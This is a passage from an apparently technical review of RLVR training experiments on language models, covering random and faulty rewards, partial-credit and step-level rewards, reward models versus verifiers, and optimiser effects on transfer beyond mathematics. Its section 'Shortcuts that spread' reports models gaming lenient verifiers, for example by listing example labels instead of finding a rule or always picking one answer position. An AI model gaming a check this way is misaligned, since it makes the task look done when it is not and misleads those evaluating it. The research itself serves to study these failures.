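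**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues propose that training on random rewards does less harm to a more accurate model, and is more likely to help it, because the model produces fewer wrong rollouts to reinforce by mistake. This fits the general pattern that stronger models benefit more, but it explains a lack of harm better than a large improvement. It also doesn't predict which strong models will improve. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that random rewards gave only marginal gains to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

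Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after mid-training had begun. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Both models had the same number of mistakenly rewarded rollouts in each comparison, so the quality of the rollouts can't explain why the later model gained more.

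In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real questions. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, no run got above 23%. The model probably learned to respond to the instruction in a way that let it use arithmetic it could already do, since it could hardly have learned arithmetic from random tokens.

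Some of the Qwen gains may have the same source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the standard chat template, the markers used to format a conversation, sharply reduced the base model's score on MATH-500. Much of the apparent improvement from RL only restored the performance the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including that of Shao and colleagues, with official results for the same models. They argue that an improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from better prompting alone.

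None of the three explanations accounts for every result, and they partly explain different things. Clipping could give random updates a direction, while contamination, the code habit or a poorly used skill could explain why that direction leads to correct answers. The evidence that the model already had the ability is much stronger than the evidence for any one mechanism that brings it out.

The dispute affects what counts as an in-domain gain, and therefore how well training appears to transfer. If 21 of the 29 points that Qwen gained on MATH-500 don't depend on correct rewards, those points had little to do with learning mathematics, and a study that compares all 29 with the gain in law or medicine will make transfer look worse than it is.

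### Effects outside the training domain

The table shows how rarely experiments with faulty rewards test a different kind of task.

| Study | Faulty reward | Test problems | Out-of-distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Random flips | New Python problems of the same kind | No |
| Plesner and colleagues | Random flips, model verifiers | New problems from the training benchmark | No |
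| Zhu and Kang | Wrong answer keys | Competition mathematics, database queries | No, though some problems are newer than the model |
| Zhang | Leaky tests | MBPP and HumanEval+ | Slightly: a second set of Python exercises |
| Shao and colleagues | Random, wrong and format-only | Competition mathematics | No, though AIME 2025 is newer than the model |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues | Random, wrong and inverted | MATH-500, new arithmetic | No |
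| Chen and colleagues | Random | Mostly MATH-500 | No |
| Mao and colleagues | Random | Mostly new arithmetic word problems | No, except after training on random tokens |

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of random rewards across domains. The team trained OLMo 3, after its SFT stage, with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. By step 400, its accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test, had dropped from 86% to about 32%. Its other scores fell much less, from about 65% to 62% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from about 79% to 77% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. When the team instead used 10,000 prompts from mathematics, code and instruction following, all three scores collapsed.

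The damage therefore spread to other mathematics problems but little beyond them, as Cheng and colleagues' theory of overlapping representations would predict. The result also suggests that a faulty mathematics reward alone does not make a model much worse at unrelated tasks. The comparison between the two sets of prompts is less clear, because the broad set was also 100 times larger and the model saw each prompt less often.

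Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also depends on the training prompts. Training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts improved the model's mathematics scores, as Shao and colleagues would expect. Using 10,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations instead barely raised its MATH score and lowered its AMC score.

Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found much greater damage outside the training domain. After training on mathematics with uncorrected reward errors, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-C, a set of school science questions. This is the strongest sign that errors in a mathematics reward can harm performance in other subjects, but such a large fall on simple science questions could also mean that the model had stopped giving its answers in the expected form.

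## Experiments that change what the reward measures

Random label noise mostly slows learning, so removing it has limited benefit. But even a perfectly accurate reward can miss important differences between responses. It may give the same score to a program that fails one test and a program that fails them all, or to a sound derivation and a lucky guess. Several groups have therefore changed what the reward measures while keeping the base model and optimiser the same. Their rewards give credit for partial success, correct steps, reasoning that a second model can finish, or responses that people would probably prefer.

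### Partial credit on puzzles the model never solves

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, started from puzzles that their model could not solve at all. The puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language with two kinds of instruction. One removes the first colour on the tape and branches based on that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, a program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject the rest. Because the language is new, the model's pretraining data could not have contained solutions written in it.

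Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 HAS test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 742 other HAS puzzles, using three different rewards.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Rises for about 100 steps, then levels off with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
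| Share of tests passed, then the all-or-nothing reward | Fewer than 1% of programs pass every test for about 450 steps, then success climbs abruptly to nearly 100% |

The all-or-nothing reward fails because every group contains only failures. All 12,800 attempts before training failed, but the success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 4,300. At that rate, training would have produced a success about every six steps, since each step used 768 rollouts. The run made no progress, so the true rate was probably much lower.

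Partial credit creates differences in reward within groups, but a program can earn a lot of it without solving the puzzle. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests whose tapes lack the pattern. That is probably why the second run levelled off. Partial credit was still useful as a warm-up, because it made complete solutions common enough for the model to learn from the stricter reward. If 0.5% of programs pass every test, about four of the 48 groups in each step contain a success. At 0.01%, only about one group in every 13 steps does.

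These runs separate the effects of signal strength and training length better than most. The partial-credit run had plenty of signal and still stalled, so a denser reward was not enough. The all-or-nothing run had an accurate reward but no successes to reward, so extra steps would have helped only if the model had succeeded by chance. The staged run needed the dense reward to get started and then several hundred steps of the strict one. Anyone who had stopped it 400 steps after the switch would have concluded that it had failed too. Other long runs also show long plateaus before sudden gains.

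The result also counts against the view that the base model lacked the skill and RL could not supply it. Nobody showed the model a solution, yet after training it solved every test puzzle. As with the gains on BoxNet, a defender of that view could still reply that the base model's success rate was tiny rather than zero.

The recipe failed on PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. The partial-credit score rose a little and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. Partial credit seems to help only when increasing it moves the model towards a full solution.

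Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with easier puzzles. They trained the model on basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. After training on REGEX, which involves matching patterns of colours as HAS does, the model mastered HAS almost completely. After training on COMPR, which treats the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold, the model never got beyond a low pass rate on HAS. The amount of intermediate training was similar (560 and 535 puzzles), and so was the reward. Practice on one family therefore did transfer to another, provided both needed the same kind of procedure.

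The researchers tested the HAS skill only on new HAS puzzles, so it is much less clear how far that skill transferred. They tested transfer more broadly on another task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving polygons, with an all-or-nothing reward throughout. The model could already solve some of the easiest problems, so it needed no warm-up. It trained for 300 steps on the easiest level of six problem types.

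| Test problems | Success after RL |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level up) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| New combinations of practised features | 60–70% |
| Perfectly periodic paths | Near 0% |

The model's success on combined problems is surprising because it solved almost none of them before training, and *OMEGA* had found weak transfer to combined skills in mathematics. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine, because a program can include one module for a moving box and another for gravity. This explanation seems right, so the result may not extend to problems where combining skills takes insight.

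They interpret the failure on periodic paths as an inability to find a qualitatively new strategy, but a correct simulator handles a periodic path like any other. These tests also required positions at a series of times and could place the ball between two rotating polygons. The failures may come from the new format or from small errors that build up over many bounces. None of the bouncing-ball tests compares different rewards, so they don't show whether partial credit helps or hurts transfer.

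### A few worked solutions from a teacher

Partial credit works only for tasks with natural parts, such as a set of tests, and not for a mathematics problem with a single final answer. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first taught the model a few solutions, which produced some successes in groups where every attempt had failed.

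The method has three rounds. Each round begins by sampling up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find those the model solves rarely or never. A teacher model writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model being trained learns to imitate the solutions. It then trains with ordinary GRPO on a selection of problems that usually leaves out the easiest. The imitation step is meant to raise the success rate on hard problems just above zero, so that groups of attempts begin to contain both successes and failures.

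Across five models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The contrast was greatest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, where pass@256 was 73.6% before training, 55.4% after plain RLVR and 88.0% after the curriculum. The RL stage used the same reward in both cases, so rewarding only final answers does not inevitably reduce coverage.

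The study doesn't show that the gain came from rescuing all-failed groups. Cai and colleagues did not test a model that had only imitated the teacher, so RL's share of the gain is unknown. The three Qwen models for which they report details had failed all 256 attempts on only 3–6% of the training problems, or 10–16% if problems that took more than 32 attempts are included. Most of the training set therefore supplied a usable signal from the start. For Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR beat the curriculum on two of the three tests, even at 256 attempts.

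There are also signs of a measurement problem. Cai and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 49.8% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.0% for the same model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures are 9.2% and 24.8%. If the low scores come from answers that the grader couldn't parse, a few dozen worked solutions, each ending in a boxed answer, could produce a large gain without improving the model's mathematics.

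The single-attempt scores are also unreliable because they are inconsistent. The main results give the Qwen2.5-7B curriculum model 63.9% on MATH-500 with one attempt, but the full curve gives 46.1% with one attempt and 63.9% with two. The pass@256 results don't have this inconsistency and are the better evidence. The training and all three tests are mathematical, so the study measures coverage of harder problems, not transfer to other subjects.

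### Rewarding the steps

Partial credit and teaching make the reward less sparse, but they don't address the other criticism of outcome rewards, that good and bad reasoning score the same if the answer is right. Testing that criticism requires a reliable check on every step, which is hard to build for ordinary mathematics. Two groups therefore trained very small models from scratch on artificial problems where a program can check every step.

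In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used arithmetic word problems in which some quantities depend on others, such as the numbers of different animals in a zoo. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, applied RL to problems with 11 to 14, and tested on problems with up to 20. The ordinary reward scored the final answer. A mixed reward combined that score with the share of correct steps, and a strict reward gave credit for a correct answer only when every step was also correct.

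Including the steps in the reward raised single-attempt accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4–5%. Among the mixtures, a weight of 80% on the steps and 20% on the answer gave the best balance. The strict reward also produced substantial gains.

The strict reward is the most informative of these because it is sparser than the ordinary one. It rewards only some of the rollouts that a final-answer reward would, and gives nothing for partial success. If sparsity were the main obstacle, the strict reward should have made results worse, so the improvement suggests that what the reward covers matters more. A final-answer reward strengthens some faulty reasoning that happens to work on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and that reasoning presumably fails more often on longer problems.

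This conclusion is weaker because Zhang and colleagues counted a test answer as correct only if all its steps were also correct. Models trained with a reward for steps were trained on what the test measured, while the others were not rewarded for writing out every step. Some of the 4–5% difference may therefore come from more complete working rather than from reaching the right answer more often.

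Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, varied the weight on the steps more finely and looked at four kinds of reasoning. Their 107-million-parameter models read short stories in which people lend, sell, break and repair objects. For a deductive question, the model must work out where an object ended up or what state it is in. An abductive question leaves out one event or starting fact, which the model must work out. In the other two kinds, the model uses the characters' family relations to infer a rule from examples or to complete an analogy.

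A wrong answer earns nothing in this design. For a correct answer, the reward is

R = λ · P + (1 − λ)

where P is 1 if the written steps match the true sequence completely and 0 otherwise, and λ is the weight on the steps. With λ = 0, only the answer matters. The step reward can't rescue a group of wrong answers, so it does nothing for sparsity. It only separates correct answers with sound reasoning from the rest.

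Even so, it can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose three of six rollouts give the right answer, but only one of them has the right steps. With λ = 0, all three have an advantage of +0.5 before scaling. With λ = 0.8, the rewards are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and three zeros, with a mean of about 0.23. The rollout with the right steps now has an advantage of +0.77, while the two that reached the right answer with wrong steps have −0.03, so training makes those two slightly less likely. With λ = 0.2, those two still have a positive advantage of +0.37, compared with +0.57 for the rollout with the right steps.

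Zhu and colleagues tried six values of λ with two different mixes of training problems. With λ = 0, abductive accuracy fell below its pre-RL level in both mixes. Raising λ to 0.2 recovered the loss, and deductive gains were largest at 0.8. Inductive and analogy scores also improved, though without a clear trend above 0.2. An outcome reward can therefore make a model worse at a kind of problem it is training on, even when no wrong answer is rewarded. Abduction may be the most vulnerable because a model can guess a plausible missing event without tracing the story backwards.

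This experiment has the same weakness as Zhang and colleagues' experiment: a test answer counted as correct only if its steps also matched. The models trained on answers alone might have found the missing event as often as before but left out parts of the trace. Each setting was also run only once. The drop appeared in both mixes, so chance is a less likely explanation, but the cause remains uncertain.

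Rewarding the steps also did not make abductive reasoning transfer. With λ fixed at 0.8, Zhu and colleagues trained models on different ranges of story length and complexity, then tested them outside those ranges. The other three kinds of reasoning kept about 50–70% of their gains outside the training range. Abductive coverage at 128 attempts fell significantly below its starting level for six of the ten training ranges and rose significantly for none. The largest fall, 17.9 points, came after training on everything except the short, simple stories used in pretraining. The model got worse at these easiest problems once it stopped training on them, even with a good reward for the steps of other problems.

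### Reasoning that another model can finish

Checking every step is impossible for most real tasks, so Lee and colleagues looked for an automatic substitute. Their method, reinforcement learning with transferable reward (RLTR), cuts off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and gives the partial reasoning to a second, smaller model with fixed parameters. If the second model reaches the right answer from there, the first model earns a reward. "Transferable" here refers to passing reasoning from one model to another. The tests partly address the separate question of whether the method also helps a model transfer its skills to new problems.

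Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 3,000 competition problems, with ten times as much weight on the handover as on the model's own answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Before RL | Answer reward only | RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 32.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

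RLTR did better than the answer-only reward on every test. Its gains were larger on three of the four tests that differ from the training problems than on MATH-500, but small on GPQA, the only test outside mathematics. The improvement on MATH-500 is within noise, since the paper elsewhere reports 76.8% for the answer-only model. Lee and colleagues also found that RLTR reached 76.2% on MATH-500 in 40 steps, while the answer-only reward took 100, so the main benefit on that test seems to have been faster training.

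With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 95.2% of MATH-500, the RLTR model 95.0% and the answer-only model 92.2%. Both trained models used the same optimiser and training problems, so the answer-only model's loss of coverage depends at least partly on what the reward measures, rather than on policy gradients alone.

Two other results suggest that RLTR doesn't simply reward better reasoning. When the second model was a Llama model instead of a Qwen one, accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.0%, below the answer-only run. Generally sound reasoning should help any competent model, so part of the benefit probably comes from writing in a style that a closely related model continues well. And when Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RLTR made it more consistent but less accurate on any one attempt. Its average accuracy on MATH-500 was 45.0%, against 50.0% with the answer reward,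 but taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 63.4%, against 59.8%.

The handover is also a loose test of the opening's quality. If the second model can solve the problem unaided, almost any harmless opening earns the reward. If the handover comes late, the opening may already contain the answer.

### A verifier or a reward model

All of these rewards depend on a known correct answer or a set of tests. Conversation has neither, so chatbot developers have long relied on reward models trained on preferences. Studies that compare the two approaches usually change the prompts along with the reward, which makes the results hard to interpret. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately.

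Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts, 60 rounds of training and the same optimiser, PPO. PPO is an older policy-gradient method that takes its baseline from a second trained network instead of a group average. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from several mostly scientific subjects, or requests from ordinary chatbot conversations. Either a verifier or a reward model scored the responses, and the reward model did so without a reference answer.

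The last two columns of the table come from open-ended tests, in which a language model judges each response against one from another model. The columns give the percentage of comparisons won, which AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
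| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

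The choice of prompts and reward affects the two kinds of task very differently. It hardly changes scores on mathematics and code. A model trained on chat requests, with no correct answers to learn from, scored within a point of the model trained on mathematics on both MATH-500 and HumanEval. The mathematics model led only on AIME, the hardest of these tests.

On open-ended tasks, the choice of reward and the choice of prompts both matter, and they interact. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 for mathematics prompts but 12.7 for questions from several subjects. Correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in helpfulness, so a reward that measures helpfulness can do less to separate them than it can with responses to more open prompts. A verifier gives no credit for helpfulness, and training with one on more prompts did not make up for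 that. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model works for mathematics because human preferences already reflect correctness to some extent. That is plausible, but another explanation fits at least as well. The base model may already have had most of the ability, and any reasonable training may have brought it out. Training on mathematics prompts, which contain almost no programming, raised the HumanEval score by 24 points. Random rewards had also produced large gains in some earlier Qwen models. The study's main comparison doesn't include a run with random rewards, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

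Some evidence suggests that the improvement went beyond formatting. On MATH-500, only 1.8% of the base model's responses had sound reasoning but the wrong format, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20–22% after training. The trained models also outscored the base model on AIME at every number of attempts up to 32.

One verifiable test, the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, seems to break the pattern. The two verifier runs scored 43.4% and 38.9%, no better than the base model's 43.4%, while reward-model runs scored between 45.5% and 49.0%. These scores are weak evidence that the reward model transfers better to science. Chat runs with two smaller reward models scored 41.9% and 42.9%, and the test has 198 questions, so differences of several points can easily arise by chance.

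The open-ended scores also need some caution, because the judge and the reward model may share preferences that people don't, most obviously for longer or more heavily formatted responses. After a correction for length and formatting, chat training still scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 77.0% against 62.8% for mathematics with a verifier.

The verifier's success may matter more than its shortfall for the larger question of transfer. Training on competition mathematics alone raised the open-ended scores from 4.3% to 29.9% and from 26.5% to 64.2%. Much of that gain probably came from a raw base model learning to answer the request and stop, as Qwen did on short reading questions in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Even so, RL taught this behaviour in one domain, and it helped in a very different one.

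### Shortcuts that spread

A reward can also measure the wrong thing, which lets the model earn it by a shortcut. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (April 2026) compared training with a verifier that accepts shortcuts and training with one that rejects them, and found that the shortcuts developed only with the verifier that accepts them. For example, a task may ask for a general rule behind some labelled examples. A model can list the label of each example without finding any rule, and a verifier that checks only those examples will accept the list. A verifier that also tests the answer on an equivalent problem with the names changed will reject it.

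Such a loophole rewards the same behaviour every time, unlike random noise. It can also go unnoticed because the training score keeps rising and the answers pass.

If the correct option in a set of multiple-choice training questions is usually in the same position, a model can earn the reward by choosing that position without working out the answer. Researchers have found that models with this habit also favoured the same position in questions on unrelated subjects.

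That result counts against any general claim that RL in language models doesn't transfer. The habit of choosing the third option transferred easily between subjects, although it came from the same kind of policy-gradient update that often fails to transfer mathematical skill to law or medicine. The difference is probably how widely the learned behaviour applies. A model can choose the third option on every multiple-choice question, but a good way of counting rectangles in an octagon applies to very few problems, and even for a dodecagon the model has to extend it correctly.

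Cheng and colleagues' theory makes a similar prediction, because a habit triggered by a question's format should spread to any question the model represents similarly. If so, what the reward measures matters a great deal. If a shortcut and a sound method both earn full reward during training, and the shortcut depends only on format, the shortcut may well transfer more widely.

In some cases, a model may score poorly outside its training domain because it readily transferred a shortcut for collecting the reward, although the usual assumption is that nothing useful carried over. The model that came to rely on BabyAI's list of valid actions and then did badly at shopping may be an example, though a smaller version improved after the same training. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a transferred shortcut from a failure to transfer a skill. A better test would swap the position of the options,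 or remove whatever cue the shortcut needs, and see whether the score changes.

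## Experiments that change the optimiser

The same reward can produce different models, depending on how the training algorithm turns scores into updates. Several groups have varied this step while keeping the reward and training problems fixed. Most wanted to stop a model's answers from becoming too alike, and most tested only mathematics. The few that also tested other subjects provide the most direct evidence on the optimisation explanation for poor transfer.

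### How likely answers crowd out the rest

Policy entropy measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. It is high when many continuations are plausible and zero when the model is certain of the next token. It usually falls during RLVR because of a feedback loop. The model samples a likely correct answer more often than a rare correct one, so the likely answer is rewarded more often and becomes even more likely.

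Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 30%. The average reward is 0.7, so every correct answer has an advantage of 0.3. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model in which each option has its own adjustable score, or logit. On average, an update changes a logit in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage, which is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for B. A's logit therefore rises six times as much as B's, although both methods are correct. Ordinary gradient steps can drift away from the ideal end point given by the reweighting formula in the theory of RLVR, where A and B keep their original ratio.

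Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted an equation to this pattern:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. As H approaches zero, R approaches b − a, which implies that further training cannot raise accuracy above that value. The equation describes runs without entropy control, so a different optimiser need not follow the same curve. It is also no evidence that the same relation holds in domains outside training.

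Clipping is one way to change the curve. With the usual 20% limits, a token with probability 0.9 can never reach its upper bound, but a token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The same small change to a logit also causes a relative change in probability about ten times larger for the rarer token.

The upper bound therefore mostly limits how much the probability of rare tokens that led to success can rise, which lowers entropy. The lower bound mostly limits how far the probability of rare tokens that appeared in failures can fall, which raises entropy. The lower bound can also stop a likely token's probability from falling, which is the case that matters in the clipping explanation of gains from random rewards. The net effect therefore depends on which tokens reach the bounds. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, raises the upper bound so that the probability of rare tokens can rise more.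 As *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) describes, DAPO also discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward, so a comparison between DAPO and GRPO tests both changes together.

Rewarding successes and penalising failures also affect entropy differently. Reinforcing one correct answer takes probability from everything else, including other correct answers. Penalising a wrong answer moves its probability to the alternatives, mostly those the model already favours. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Training that only penalised failures improved pass@k in mathematics up to k = 256, while training that only rewarded successes raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@k at large k. This is good evidence that rewarding successes causes much of the narrowing, but the experiments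 did not test transfer to other subjects.

### Rare solutions that a group misses

A finite group of rollouts makes the loop worse. If a model solves a problem with probability μ, and a particular rare kind of correct solution has probability τ, a group of N rollouts can contain both successes and failures without containing the rare solution. Plyusov and colleagues show that this happens with probability

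(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the probability that a group produces an update but lacks the rare solution is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Groups of two often produce no update, and groups of 32 usually include the rare solution. Groups of eight, a common choice, often produce an update without including the rare solution, which makes the solutions that did appear more likely and the rare one less likely.

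To counter this, F-GRPO shrinks the update on problems the model already solves easily. It multiplies each advantage by (1 − the share of correct rollouts)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. A group with seven correct rollouts out of eight keeps 35% of its normal weight, and a group with one keeps 94%.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics with the same reward throughout. The last two columns average three tests: following precise instructions (IFEval), logic puzzles (SynLogic) and science questions (GPQA-Diamond). CISPO is a variant of GRPO that limits the weight of a token's update instead of dropping the token.

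| Optimiser | Mathematics pass@1 | Mathematics pass@256 | Other tests pass@1 | Other tests pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 18.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 17.7 | 61.7 |
| GRPO (8), lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
| GRPO (8), entropy bonus | 37.8 | 69.5 | 18.7 | 59.9 |
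| GRPO (8), KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 60.0 |
| F-GRPO (8) | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |
| DAPO (8) | 39.4 | 69.3 | 15.7 | 58.4 |
| CISPO (8) | 39.5 | 73.2 | 14.9 | 59.0 |

Coverage in mathematics is lowest for groups of eight, roughly as the formula suggests. But groups of two use a quarter as many rollouts per problem and more often produce no update, so part of their high coverage probably comes from the model changing less during training.

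The run with a lower learning rate reduces the average update size by as much as F-GRPO does. It reproduces 5.1 of the 6.2 points of coverage that F-GRPO adds in mathematics, but only 2.0 of the 7.4 points it adds on the other tests. Choosing which problems to update on therefore seems to matter more for transfer than for mathematics, where smaller updates alone produce most of the gain.

A maze experiment in the same study shows that coverage can fall even when the model has no alternative solutions to lose. Each maze had a single path that counted as correct, yet coverage under ordinary GRPO still fell during training. The model had therefore stopped solving some mazes that it could solve before.

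### Which problems the model loses

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on olympiad-level mathematics, using three random seeds, and sorted problems by how often the base model solved them. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The losses were concentrated in "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Coverage of these problems fell by 39 points.

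Zhou argues that most groups on such problems contain only failures and provide no signal. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the parameters that all problems share, and the rare correct answer can disappear before training samples it. The size of the effect is uncertain because Zhou counts 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems overall, and these counts can't both describe the same set.

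The proposed remedy samples eight attempts from the base model on each problem. If all eight fail, it skips the GRPO update for that problem and applies only a penalty for moving away from the base model. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%.

One control run complicates this explanation. When Zhou dropped the protected problems from training, coverage of boundary problems fell by 12 points instead of 39, even though the updates on easier problems continued. If those updates caused most of the loss, dropping the hard problems should have helped much less. GRPO's own updates on hard problems may cause much of the loss, perhaps by reinforcing the few attempts that pass by luck. Protecting a random 70% of problems also reduced the loss, to 24 points, so some of the benefit comes from training on less. Each control was run only once, and all the tests are mathematical.

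Kim and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimisation, which first finds the small change to the parameters that would most worsen the training objective, then computes the update with that change applied. This favours solutions that still work when the parameters shift slightly. They do this only every few steps, so it adds almost no training time.

They then counted which problems Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could solve before and after training, averaged over five mathematics tests. After ordinary GRPO, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of all problems, but it could solve 5.4% that it couldn't before. With the flat version, it lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. The base model solved 64.0% of the problems, so after ordinary GRPO it failed about one in ten of those it could solve before.

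These figures are less decisive than they look. Three of the five tests have only 30 problems each, so one AIME problem moves the average by 0.67 points, and GRPO's net loss of 0.9 points amounts to one or two problems. The uncertainty ranges for pass@256 also overlap, at 64.8 ± 3.7 for GRPO and 67.3 ± 3.0 for the flat version.

MATH-500, the largest test, shows no gain (72.7% against 72.5%). Its scores are also oddly low, given that coverage on the harder AMC test is above 95%. AMC answers are plain numbers, while many MATH-500 answers are expressions, so the grader may be rejecting correct ones. The paper's "cross-domain" experiment trains and tests on the same kind of Python exercise, so it shows that the method works for code but doesn't test whether mathematics training transfers to code.

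### Variety and results outside mathematics

Only the last two columns of the F-GRPO table measure whether keeping answers varied helps on other tests. An entropy bonus, which adds a reward for less certain predictions, raised accuracy on those tests by 1.6 points and coverage by 4.0. This is modest evidence for the bonus, but a KL penalty did slightly better on both measures, so the benefit may come from limiting how far the model moves rather than from entropy itself. In Zhou's single run, an entropy bonus raised coverage from 68.4% to 70.8% but cut accuracy from 25.0% to 22.9%.

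Every trained model in the table covers less than the base model outside mathematics, including the ones that cover more in mathematics. Training with groups of two, for example, raised coverage by 4.5 points in mathematics and lowered it by 3.4 elsewhere. Preserving variety on the training problems evidently doesn't guarantee variety on other problems.

Judging an optimiser only by its training domain can be misleading. Plyusov and colleagues trained three models on mathematics with both DAPO and GRPO. In every model, DAPO scored 1.3 to 5.2 points higher than GRPO on mathematics but 1.4 to 1.6 points lower on the other tests. Instruction following fell in all three. The verifier and training set were the same, so the reward alone can't explain the difference.

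But the order reversed for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on logic puzzles. DAPO scored 57.1% on the puzzles and 38.7% on the other tests, most of which were mathematical this time, while GRPO scored 40.1% and 31.7%. So none of these optimisers transfers best in general. DAPO may have done better here because its much larger gain in the training domain outweighed any damage elsewhere.

The measurements outside mathematics are also poor. On GPQA-Diamond, which offers four options per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.3% after training with ordinary GRPO and 15.0% with F-GRPO, while guessing would score about 25%. Changes this far below chance probably depend more on whether the model gives a readable answer than on its knowledge of science. On the logic puzzles, where guessing matters less, F-GRPO improved accuracy only from 7.9% to 8.7%.

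### The preference for small changes

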